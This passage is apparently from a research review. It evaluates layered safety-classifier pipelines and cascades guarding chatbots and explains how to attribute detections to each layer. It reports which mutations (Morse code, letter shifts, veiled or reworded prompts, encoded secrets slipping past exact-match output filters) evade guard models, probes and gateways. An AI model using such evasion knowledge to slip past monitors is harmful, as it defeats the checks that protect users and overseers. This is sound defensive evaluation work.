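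Evaluators can include these people by building the control set from text that resembles their writing. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish test collection, imitates ordinary errors by adding between 1 and 20 altered accent marks, keyboard slips or scanning mistakes to each text. For a chatbot with many second-language users, evaluators would do better to use harmless messages written by those users and report a separate false alarm rate for each group.

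## Layered pipelines compared with single models

An operator whose classifier misses altered text can add a second check instead of retraining the classifier. How much this helps depends on how the operator combines the two results and on whether both checks miss the same texts.

### Five ways to combine checks

Suppose an operator has a word list, a small classifier and a guard model, and someone sends "Please w.a.t.e.r the g.a.r.d.e.n tomorrow". The word list finds no match. The small classifier returns a score of 0.6, above its 0.5 threshold for "harmful". The guard model returns 0.1. With these invented results, whether the sentence gets through depends on how the operator arranges the three filters.

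| Arrangement | What happens to the sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer checks every text, and any layer can block it | All three run, and the small classifier flags it | Blocked |
| Later layers check only what earlier ones did not block | The word list passes it, the small classifier blocks it, and the guard model never runs | Blocked |
| Later layers check only uncertain texts | The score of 0.6 lies between limits of 0.2 and 0.9, so the guard model decides | Allowed |
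| The layers vote | One of three flags it | Allowed |
| A repair stage comes first | A program deletes the full stops, and the small classifier gives the plain sentence 0.02 | Allowed |

Running the layers in order and stopping at the first block always gives the same verdict as running every layer and blocking if any layer does, provided no layer's verdict depends on another's. Stopping early skips only the checks after the first block. Most messages are harmless and pass every layer, so this avoids little computation.

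Voting and referring uncertain texts both let the harmless sentence through here. They would also let through a harmful text that only the small classifier had flagged.

Some operators use a first layer that can only pass a text or refer it to the next layer. The first layer can't cause a false alarm by itself, so the operator can set it to refer far more texts than anyone would want to block. But no later layer checks the texts it passes, so any harmful text it misses gets through the whole pipeline.

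### The arithmetic of combined errors

Suppose two layers each miss 20% of harmful texts and flag 2% of harmless ones. If either layer can block a text, a harmful text gets through only when both miss it. The chance of this is

both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each layer and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same texts. The table also shows the opposite rule, which blocks a text only if both layers flag it. It assumes the same correlation for misses and false alarms, though real layers may differ in this.

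| Correlation | Missed, either can block | False alarms, either can block | Missed, both must flag | False alarms, both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 3.96% | 36% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.98% | 28% | 1.02% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 20% | 2% |

If two layers each miss 20% of harmful texts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, then blocking a text whenever either layer flags it cuts the miss rate to 4% but raises the false alarm rate to almost 4%. Five such layers would wrongly flag 9.6% of harmless texts.

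Some of the pipeline's improvement may come from flagging more texts. A single classifier would also miss fewer harmful texts if the operator lowered its threshold until its false alarm rate reached 4%. A fair comparison therefore requires the same false alarm rate for both.

The correlation between classifiers' errors can also differ between mutation families. In the JRC study, Llama Guard 3 8B and MD-Judge each missed every prompt in Morse code, so the two together would also miss them all. Llama Guard missed 32% of the veiled prompts and MD-Judge missed 39%. Together they would miss about 12% if their errors were independent, but 32% if MD-Judge also missed everything that Llama Guard missed.

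### Layers that fail for different reasons

Two guard models with similar training data and tokenizers will probably miss many of the same altered texts, while a check that works differently may miss different ones. For example, the characters-per-token filter by Zychlinski and Kainan can flag the letter-shifted text that Llama Guard 3 8B mostly missed. The filter adds almost no computation, because the chatbot has to tokenize the prompt anyway. But it can't detect veiled expressions, so the operator would still need the guard model to catch them.

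To find out whether two layers share errors, evaluators can run both on the same harmful texts and measure what share of the first layer's misses the second layer catches. In the example above, the second layer catches 80% of all harmful texts. If it also catches 80% of the first layer's misses, the errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, it catches only 40% of them. Evaluators should calculate this rate separately for each mutation family, since two layers may share all their errors on ciphers and hardly any on typos.

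In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared three classifiers that Anthropic trained to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One was an activation probe on Claude Sonnet 4, the chatbot it protected. The other two were separate language models, one about three times the size of the other. The researchers set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. They then tested all three on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people who try to get harmful answers past the safeguards.

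All three classifiers learned from similar data, but the two separate models' scores correlated more with each other than the probe's did with the larger model's. Averaging the probe with the larger model stopped more harmful answers than either did alone, but averaging the two separate models helped only a little. The researchers chose the weights for these averages on the test exchanges, which favours the combinations, though equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. This is good evidence for mixing different kinds of layer, because every classifier ran on the same texts at the same refusal rate. However, the results aren't split by mutation family, and the correlation between two classifiers' scores may not reflect how often they miss the same texts.

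Google DeepMind's results also suggest that probes and language models have different weaknesses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model, on the same harmful requests about cybersecurity. On prompts altered with published attack techniques, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. On prompts that a language model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. Both sets contained added content, so these rates don't measure the effect of changing the original text alone. They also don't show how many prompts the probe and Flash both missed.

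*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports how many paraphrased attack prompts passed each layer of a pipeline. The first layer compares a prompt with stored examples of known attacks. The researchers replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 attack prompts to make them less similar to those examples. Of these prompts, 232 passed the first layer, 48 also passed the second, and 20 got a harmful answer from the chatbot. The second layer therefore caught 79% of the prompts the first had missed. To judge whether the two layers tend to miss the same prompts, evaluators would also need the second layer's detection rate on all 1,440.

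With the original wording, 6.9% of the prompts passed the second layer and 4.9% got a harmful answer. After rewording, the figures were 3.3% and 1.4%. The researchers suggest that the synonyms may have weakened the prompts. If so, some reworded prompts were no longer valid variants, which partly explains the pipeline's low miss rate on the reworded set.

### A staged pipeline with a linear classifier

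Few studies compare a whole pipeline with a single model, and some headline figures that appear to make this comparison do not. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, report an accuracy of 93.4%, against 35.1% for Google's ShieldGemma, and a processing time of 47 seconds, against about 450. The accuracy figures are for two single classifiers, but the times are for two pipelines.

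The more accurate classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up a learned weight for each word or phrase in the text. Before it runs, a program lowercases the text, removes punctuation and drops any word that contains a non-letter character. This cleaning is a crude repair stage, because it would delete "n00n" instead of restoring "noon".

The paper treats harmless prompts as the "positive" class, so its "specificity" is the share of attacks blocked. The table shows its results converted to miss rates and false alarm rates.

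| Classifier | Attacks missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 3.5% | 13.0% | 93.4% |
| Two neural classifiers together | 49.4% | 5.5% | 65.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 95.4% | 2.3% | 35.1% |

ShieldGemma let almost everything through by Rao and colleagues' own definitions, although they write that it blocked most inputs, including harmless ones. The SVM also had an advantage because it was trained on over 28,000 prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, while ShieldGemma is a general guard model for harmful content. The SVM would probably do worse on a collection left out of training.

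Rao and colleagues then ran three pipelines on the 1,456 attacks in the test set. A pipeline of the SVM, the neural classifiers and a search for similar known attacks blocked 1,405 of them, or 96.5%. The SVM alone blocked the same share. If both figures are right, the other two layers caught nothing that the SVM had missed. If the layers' errors were independent, the neural classifiers alone should have caught about half of the remaining 51 attacks. These layers work in quite different ways, so layers with different designs don't necessarily catch different texts.

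This pipeline took 47 seconds on average, and one with ShieldGemma, the neural classifiers, the similarity search and a set of rules took 450 seconds. The neural classifiers and the similarity search took 30 seconds without the SVM. The paper gives no false alarm rate for any of the pipelines.

The SVM and the pipeline that contains it received the same attacks, so their misses can be compared fairly. But the results combine all mutation families, and many of the attacks added content to a request, so we can't tell from these results whether adding layers helps catch attacks that use typos or ciphers.

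### Several judging models against one

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tested whether several general models together detect attacks better than one. The researchers work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which runs a shared safeguard for public service chatbots. Their test set contained 770 harmless prompts from those chatbots and 159 computer-generated attacks.

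Five models each scored every prompt from 0 to 1. The researchers saved the scores and averaged them, with weights, for every combination of two, three or four models. They chose the weights and threshold on four fifths of the prompts and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set. All combinations therefore drew on the same prompts and the same saved scores.

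| Number of models | Best combination | F1 | Combinations that beat their best smaller subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1 | 0.880 | – |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | 0.896 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | The same two and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | The same three and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.899 | 0 of 5 |

The best combination of three models made only about six or seven fewer errors on 929 prompts than GPT-5.1 alone. The true gain is probably smaller, because the researchers chose this combination out of ten based on its test results.

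Le and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting verdicts, but overfitting is another likely cause. If the search allowed a weight of zero, a larger group could always match a smaller one on the prompts used to choose the weights by giving the extra members zero weight. It could then do worse only on new prompts, because the weights fitted the old ones too closely.

The study does not report results separately for each mutation family. Most of its attacks placed a request in an invented context, so the small gains may not apply to misspelled or encoded text.

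### Output filtering against stacked defences

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference between layers. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. The team placed three secrets, including an access code, in a chatbot's instructions and ran an adaptive test in which another language model tried to extract them.

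The output filter blocked any reply that contained text from the instructions. The researchers tested it alone and together with all the other defences, running each setup three times with 5,000 attacks per run. Neither setup leaked anything. The paper gives a total of 15,000 attacks, which is probably the number for each setup, since six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.

Without the output filter, the stack leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks. The researchers rated leaks from 0 to 1, adding 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the chatbot's assigned name and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the instructions. None of the 23 leaks scored above 0.10, so none contained a complete secret. When the researchers tested the other defences one at a time, every one allowed a leak of 0.9 or more within 300 rounds of ten attacks. Stacking them therefore helped considerably but didn't stop every leak.

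The perfect result for output filtering is less impressive than it looks because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text. If the chatbot had reworded or encoded a secret, the filter would have missed it and the scoring program would have counted no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The test therefore left out the mutations that an output filter is most likely to miss.

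The attacking model also wrote new texts for each defence, so the stack and the single defences weren't tested on the same texts. Output filtering suits this task because the operator knows the secrets in advance. This isn't true of harmful content, because people can express the same harmful information in too many ways to list in advance.

### Adding a detector to a set of rules

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), a smaller project by an independent developer, ran the same texts through a single layer of 26 rule-based prompt injection detectors, then through that layer plus a detector that compares word sequences. The added detector uses a method from biology for finding related stretches of DNA or protein. It lines up the text with stored attack phrases, adds 3 points for each identical word and 2 for each listed synonym, and subtracts 1 for each unrelated or skipped word.

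Suppose the stored phrase is "the meeting starts at noon" and someone writes "the gathering begins at noon". If the program's list includes both synonym pairs, the new text scores 13 of 15 possible points, or 0.87. The detector would flag it because its threshold is 0.6.

| Test set | Attacks caught, rules alone | Attacks caught, detector added | False alarms, rules alone | False alarms, detector added |
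|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| NotInject | – | – | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | – | – |
| AgentHarm | 44 of 176 | 44 of 176 | 56 of 176 | 56 of 176 |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
| Munirathinam's own set | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The rules caught only one of the deepset attacks because most of them are reworded. Adding the detector helped most on this set, but the two layers together still missed 46 of 60. The detector helped little on LLMail-Inject, where the rules already caught nearly everything. It also raised false alarms from 0.9% to 3.8% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with suspicious vocabulary. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* similarly reports that adding signals about a prompt's structure to a trained classifier gave small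 gains, and only in some settings.

Munirathinam also tested 50 business documents, 30 of which contained reworded instructions to the chatbot. A detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style caught none of the 30 by itself. The rules, the sequence detector and the style detector together caught 22, and the reported F1 score implies 2 false alarms on the 20 harmless documents.

These tests cover rewording, but the reworded attacks weren't made from attacks that the rules had caught, so the tests can't measure how much of the original detection rate the added layer restores. The decoding test by Yang and colleagues comes closer to measuring this, because it ran the same altered prompts through Llama Guard 3 8B with and without the added stage.

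### Cost and delay

If all layers run at once, the user waits for the slowest one and the operator pays for all of them. If they run in order, the delays add up. In a cascade that refers only some texts to a second layer, the average cost per text is

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two layers and e is the share of texts that the first layer refers. The same formula gives the average delay.

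Le and colleagues measured about 1.5 seconds per prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 4.0 seconds for GPT-5.1. Running both at once would take at least 4.0 seconds. A cascade that passed 10% of prompts from the faster model to the slower one would average 1.9 seconds, but those prompts would take about 5.6 seconds. The public service chatbots in Singapore use only Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which had an F1 of 0.844.

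A fast first layer can undo the benefit of the second if it misses too many attacks. In the same study, Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier, took 0.04 seconds per prompt but caught only 15.7% of the attacks. If it decided which prompts GPT-5.1 received, using the same threshold, the cascade could catch at most 15.7% of the attacks. To catch more, an operator would have to lower the threshold and send many more prompts to GPT-5.1.

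### Production cascades

Anthropic has published measurements of several generations of its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the reply. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a system of this kind with three newer ones. The first replaced both classifiers with a single one that judges the reply together with the prompt. The second put a smaller model in front, which referred about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The third used a probe as the first stage. When the probe referred an exchange, the system combined its score (weighted 0.55) with that of the separate classifier (0.45).

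| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Smaller model, then larger model | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then separate classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

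Anthropic ran the last system on real traffic for a month starting in December 2025 without letting it block anything. Of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 50. If the probe had blocked those 5,500 exchanges itself, it would have stopped about 110 times as many as the full system.

The cascade uses roughly one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier that reads the whole exchange. Part of the saving comes from newer models and better engineering, since updating the larger classifier alone had already cut compute to a third. The cascade didn't refuse less traffic than the single classifier, which refused 0.038%. Cunningham and colleagues instead emphasise the fall from 0.38%, the refusal rate of the original 2025 system.

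The evidence on robustness is weaker. Red-teamers wrote new prompts for each system, and the chatbots and some of the test questions also changed, so the cascade and the single classifier didn't process the same texts. The red-teamers also found few weaknesses. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, a result this favourable to the newest would still occur about 15% of the time. The test on 7,000 fixed exchanges is a better comparison. In that test, a cascade of the probe and the larger separate model stopped more harmful answers than that model alone, using about a hundredth of the computation.

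OpenAI also uses a cascade, according to Cunningham and colleagues, in which a fast topic classifier determines whether the text goes to a model that uses more compute. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that allows a prompt if a probe's score is below a lower limit, flags it if the score is above an upper limit, and sends only the uncertain prompts in between to a language model. They chose the limits using separate validation data and evaluated the cascade, the probe and the language model on the same test prompts.

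The paper's error measure gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a miss. By this measure, a cascade that referred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another cascade setting also did better than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars overlap for most of the settings, so the saving is much more certain than the improvement in accuracy. The cascade results combine all the test sets, so there is no separate figure for altered text. The findings informed Google's use of probes in Gemini, but the paper gives no refusal rate from real traffic.

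Good results on a fixed test suite can also overstate a pipeline's strength. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that a general attack succeeded on none of the harmful requests, while an attack designed for one pipeline succeeded on 71%.

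## How to tell which layer of a pipeline does the work

To find out which layers of a pipeline catch altered texts, evaluators usually run an ablation study. They switch off one layer, repeat the test and count the altered texts that the pipeline caught before but now misses. The overall miss rate doesn't provide this information, which operators need because every layer adds cost, delay or false alarms.

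The number of detections lost when evaluators switch off a layer has a clear meaning if every layer checks every text and any layer can block it, although two layers that catch the same texts will each seem to add nothing. In a cascade, when evaluators switch off a later layer, a default rule has to handle the texts that earlier layers would pass to it. That rule may release them, block them or send them to another check, so the number of lost detections depends on the rule as well as on the layer.

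### An example with invented counts

Suppose the first layers of a pipeline classify most texts themselves and pass 1,000 uncertain ones, 950 harmful and 50 harmless, to a guard model. The pipeline releases one of these texts only if the guard model labels it harmless and an earlier layer gave it a low score. Only 80 of the harmful texts and 20 of the harmless ones have low scores, so the pipeline blocks the other 900 however the guard model labels them.

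The table shows the results for a guard model that is right about 90% of the texts of each kind, and for several replacements.

| Last layer | Harmful texts blocked | Harmless texts released | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model, 90% right | 942 | 18 | 960 |
| Switched off, texts released | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Switched off, texts blocked | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Always answers "harmful" | 950 | 0 | 950 |
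| Always answers "harmless" | 870 | 20 | 890 |
| Perfect classifier | 950 | 20 | 970 |

A pipeline that releases the texts when the guard model is off loses 942 detections, and an evaluator might credit the guard model with all of them. But blocking all 1,000 texts without examining them would have caught eight more. Compared with blocking everything, the guard model's verdicts add only ten correct decisions, and a perfect classifier would add only 20.

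Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, derive the general limit. A verdict matters only for texts that a "harmless" verdict can release. If these include *H* harmful and *S* harmless texts, always answering "harmful" gets the *S* texts wrong, and always answering "harmless" gets the *H* texts wrong. Therefore

largest possible gain over the better constant answer = min(*H*, *S*)

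In the example, the limit is min(80, 20) = 20. The limit holds if the release rule uses only the label, the layer affects only the texts it receives, and one text doesn't affect how the pipeline handles the next.

### Four operations on one gateway

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested this on BARBICAN, a gateway that checks for prompt injection when a language model uses external tools. Its documentation describes four tiers. The first looks for fixed patterns, and the second compares a text's meaning with known categories of attack. The third sets two thresholds for the resulting score. The fourth, the arbitrator, is a small neural classifier that judges texts that score between the thresholds. BARBICAN normally blocks any text that remains unresolved.

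The test set contained 25,000 prompts, half of them harmful. BARBICAN classified 88.26% of the prompts correctly, missing 19.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 4.2% of the harmless ones. It referred 7,453 prompts to the arbitrator, and 96.8% of these were harmful.

The researchers compared four operations, all of which other studies report as ablation:

- **Deletion** switches the layer off, and its texts follow a default rule.
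- **Constant substitution** leaves the layer in place but replaces all its verdicts with the same answer.
- **Repair** corrects a fault in the layer and changes nothing else.
- **Transplant** puts a different classifier in the layer's place.

| Operation on the arbitrator | Decisions changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, texts go to the next check as allowed | 674 | 673 more attacks missed, one fewer false alarm |
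| Deletion, texts stay unresolved | 135 | All the prompts affected were attacks |
| Deletion, BARBICAN's own fallback | 12 | 12 more attacks caught |
| Always "harmful" | 12 | 12 more attacks caught |
| Always "harmless" | 140 | 140 more attacks missed |
| Repair | 55 | 41 more attacks missed on balance |
| Transplant of a stronger classifier | 16 | 12 decisions better, 4 worse |

Deleting the arbitrator gave three different results because "off" can mean three things. In the first case, all 7,453 prompts left the review stage. A later check blocked 6,767 of them again, and the other 686 got through, including 12 that had also got through before the deletion. The 674 new passes mainly reflect the loss of the default block rather than the quality of the arbitrator's judgement. BARBICAN's own fallback treats a missing verdict as "harmful", so deleting the arbitrator but keeping that fallback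 has the same effect as making the arbitrator always answer "harmful".

The two constant answers led to different outcomes for 152 prompts, so the arbitrator's verdicts could affect only those. All 152 were attacks, so *S* in the formula was zero, and no classifier in this position could have made more correct decisions than a program that always answers "harmful". The arbitrator made 12 fewer correct decisions than that program would have.

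BARBICAN comes from the researchers' own group, so they had access to every decision, but they also chose which experiments to run. They report every run and have released the records, and many of the results are unflattering to their system. But they have an interest in the method they propose, and over 80% of the prompts came from the project's own text generator.

### Why a better classifier changed little

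The arbitrator's tokenizer had a fault that inserted "unknown" tokens between words and turned one 29-token text into 51 tokens. Fixing it raised the arbitrator's AUC on the test set from 0.39, worse than chance, to 0.86, but the gateway as a whole then missed slightly more attacks.

The repaired arbitrator labelled 2,747 prompts harmless, about twice as many as before, and 93% of them were attacks. A high share of errors among "harmless" labels is expected when nearly all the texts are harmful. In the invented example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time would label 95 of the 950 harmful texts and 45 of the 50 harmless ones as harmless, so about two thirds of its "harmless" labels would be wrong. BARBICAN's strict release rule blocked most of the mislabelled attacks, but it let 53 through, up from 12 before the repair.

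The researchers then replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's small classifier. It separated the referred prompts much better, with an AUC of 0.92, and correctly labelled 202 of them harmless, but BARBICAN released none of those. The small overall improvement could easily be due to chance.

A classifier's position in a pipeline can matter more than its accuracy. Prompt Guard 2 had far more influence in the second tier, where its scores helped decide which prompts the gateway blocked, passed or referred. It changed 1,015 decisions there and reduced both misses and false alarms.

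A test on independent texts was less favourable to the whole design. It used 900 attacks and 1,103 harmless texts from existing collections, none of them in the main test set.

| System | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BARBICAN | 31.2% | 18.0% |
| BARBICAN with Prompt Guard 2 as arbitrator | 31.2% | 18.0% |
| BARBICAN with Prompt Guard 2 in the second tier | 45.4% | 17.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 78.2% | 16.9% |

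On this material, a single small classifier did much better than the pipeline, even when the pipeline included it. The comparison also suggests that the 88.26% accuracy on the main test set depends heavily on the prompts in that set. When the researchers switched off five hand-written rules for patterns typical of the project's generator, BARBICAN made 937 fewer detections. These rules don't appear among the four documented tiers.

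### A simulation with public classifiers

To test whether these results were specific to BARBICAN, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used saved scores to simulate a cascade of public classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 blocked the prompts with the highest scores, passed those with the lowest and sent the other 3,541 to Llama Guard 3 1B. About 48% of the prompts sent to Llama Guard were harmful, and a "harmless" verdict could release 1,231 harmless ones.

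The second layer, Llama Guard, was useful here because it made 519 more correct decisions than the better constant answer. Either deleting the layer or replacing it with a constant answer would have shown that it mattered. Deletion changed 2,253 or 1,288 decisions, depending on the default rule, and constant substitution changed 1,288 or 721.

The researchers then varied which 3,000 prompts the first layer referred. When at least 97% of them were harmful, no classifier could have beaten the better constant answer by more than 80 decisions. ProtectAI v2, a good classifier, beat it by 31 to 52, but only after the researchers chose a new threshold for each group of prompts. With its usual threshold, Llama Guard did worse than a constant answer once the harmful share passed a point between 74% and 88%, depending on the release rule.

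The simulation supports the explanation that a layer has little influence when earlier layers send it almost only attacks. The evidence that a layer has more influence when it receives an even mix is weaker, because the evenly mixed groups depended on prompts from the project's own generator. Among the independent texts referred to it, Llama Guard hardly separated harmful from harmless ones (AUC 0.56), and always answering "harmless" would have been correct 11 more times.

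A layer can also lose its influence because of a change elsewhere. In early versions of BARBICAN, a store of known attacks contained some of the test prompts. The gateway referred 18,830 prompts to the arbitrator, whose "harmless" verdict could release 3,309 harmless ones. In the first version tested after the developers cleaned the store, that verdict could release none. Every version used the same arbitrator model, so a different model can't explain the change.

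### What other studies report

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also surveyed 19 layered defences against prompt injection. Sixteen were evaluated by removing or isolating layers to see which detections each layer was responsible for. None of the evaluations reports the mix of harmful and harmless texts reaching a later layer, or compares a layer with one that always gives the same answer. The survey was not systematic and included the researchers' own earlier gateway, but it suggests that this information is often missing.

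Only one of the 19 states clearly where texts go when a layer is removed. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe Uber's system for monitoring AI agents, in which a quick language-model check clears obviously harmless activity and refers the rest to a slower reasoning model. When they removed the quick check, everything went to the reasoning model. The detection rate rose from 66.7% to 80.5%, false alarms rose from none to two among 260 harmless tasks, and the cost per task rose by 29%. The quick check saves money but may cause the system to miss some attacks. The test included only 42 attacks, so the higher detection rate amounts to about five more attacks detected, which could be chance.

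Another defence in the survey, SafeHarness, calls a language model only after a fixed pattern has matched, and counts the match as a detection regardless of the model's output. That output therefore can't correct a false alarm, although the model may still rewrite the text before an agent receives it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found this in the code without running the whole system.

A result also depends on which outcomes count as a flag. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their earlier gateway on 5,000 texts. It could allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Without its optional language model, the gateway had a false alarm rate of 11.70% if referrals counted as flags and 1.51% if only blocks did. Adding the language model turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, 49 of them on harmless texts,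 but this changed the results only if referrals didn't count as flags.

The audit also found a more basic flaw in an earlier comparison, which was meant to show what the gateway's other layers added to its rule engine. The rule engine tested alone flagged 2,216 texts and the one inside the pipeline flagged 3,707, because they were different programs. The comparison had therefore changed the first layer at the same time as it added the others.

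### When the chatbot also refuses

A chatbot can refuse a harmful prompt that every classifier has let through, so a low rate of harmful answers doesn't show that the classifiers worked. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) distinguished a guard model's blocks from the chatbot's refusals by searching for the fixed message that a block produces. They counted all other refusals as the chatbot's.

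The guard model produced 41% to 45% of the refusals when it received altered prompts as a user would send them. Its share rose to 99% when the evaluators gave it the unaltered requests, while the chatbot still received the altered versions. When none of the request reached the guard model, its share was 0%. A test that gives a classifier the unaltered text by mistake can therefore make it look far more robust than it is. These shares show which component refused, but not how much harm the guard model prevented, because the chatbot might have refused the same prompts without it.

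Evaluators can also remove the classifier and measure what the chatbot does alone. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) placed Gemini 2.5 Flash behind a filter of fixed patterns and measured the same block rates as with the filter alone. In a later study, *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex*, Maiorano (2026) removed the filter to test whether the model would block attacks by itself.

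The new test used 45 seed prompts, most of them written so that the filter would not have matched them, along with paraphrases. Over five runs, a program searched 1,430 answers for fixed refusal phrases and found none, so the measured block rate was 0%. For a different set of variants, made from 25 of the seeds, a judging model classified each Gemini answer as a refusal or not. This gave block rates of 56% to 100%, depending on the type of attack.

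The two results aren't directly comparable because both the prompts and the method of recognising refusals changed. Maiorano concludes that Gemini's refusals take forms that phrase matching misses, which is plausible, but the variants may also have been easier to refuse. Applying both methods to the same answers would separate the two explanations. The earlier study used the same kind of phrase matching, so it too may have missed refusals.

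The test is also small. Its 125 judgements cover five types of attack, and the published confidence interval for one of the 100% results implies that the result is based on just five judgements. Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the answers and judged them, so it may have favoured its own. Maiorano didn't rerun the pipeline with the filter on, so the test can't show how many of these prompts the filter would have stopped. Maiorano works for the company that operates the testing platform used in the study.

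### What a pipeline report should state

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend three items for every layer that receives only some of the texts. The other items below are based on problems in the other studies and the needs of tests with altered text.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Texts reaching the layer | How many are harmful and harmless, and how many of each a "harmless" verdict can release |
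| Meaning of "off" | Whether the pipeline releases, blocks or reroutes the layer's texts, and whether a referral counts as a block |
| Constant answers | Results with the layer always answering "harmful" and always answering "harmless", plus a stronger classifier if one is available |
| Source of each block | Which layer produced it, or whether the chatbot refused, and how the test recognised refusals |
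| Input to each layer | Whether the layer received the altered text, a repaired copy or the seed text |
| Results by mutation family | The counts above for each family and for the control set |

The last item matters because the first layer may block most harmful prompts with typos but refer those with veiled wording to a second layer. The second layer could then be almost useless against typos but essential against veiled wording.

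Testing with constant answers takes only two additional runs, and developers can repeat them whenever they change the pipeline. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built a similar automatic check and tested it on faults they had added to the simulated cascade. When they disabled the release rule, so that "harmless" verdicts had no effect, the check found the fault in all 42 test settings. Comparing overall accuracy found it in 20, and monitoring the classifier's AUC found it in none, since the classifier itself had not changed. AUC monitoring was better at finding faults inside the classifier. When the researchers reversed the order of the classifier's scores, AUC monitoring found the fault in 36 settings and the new check found it in 31.
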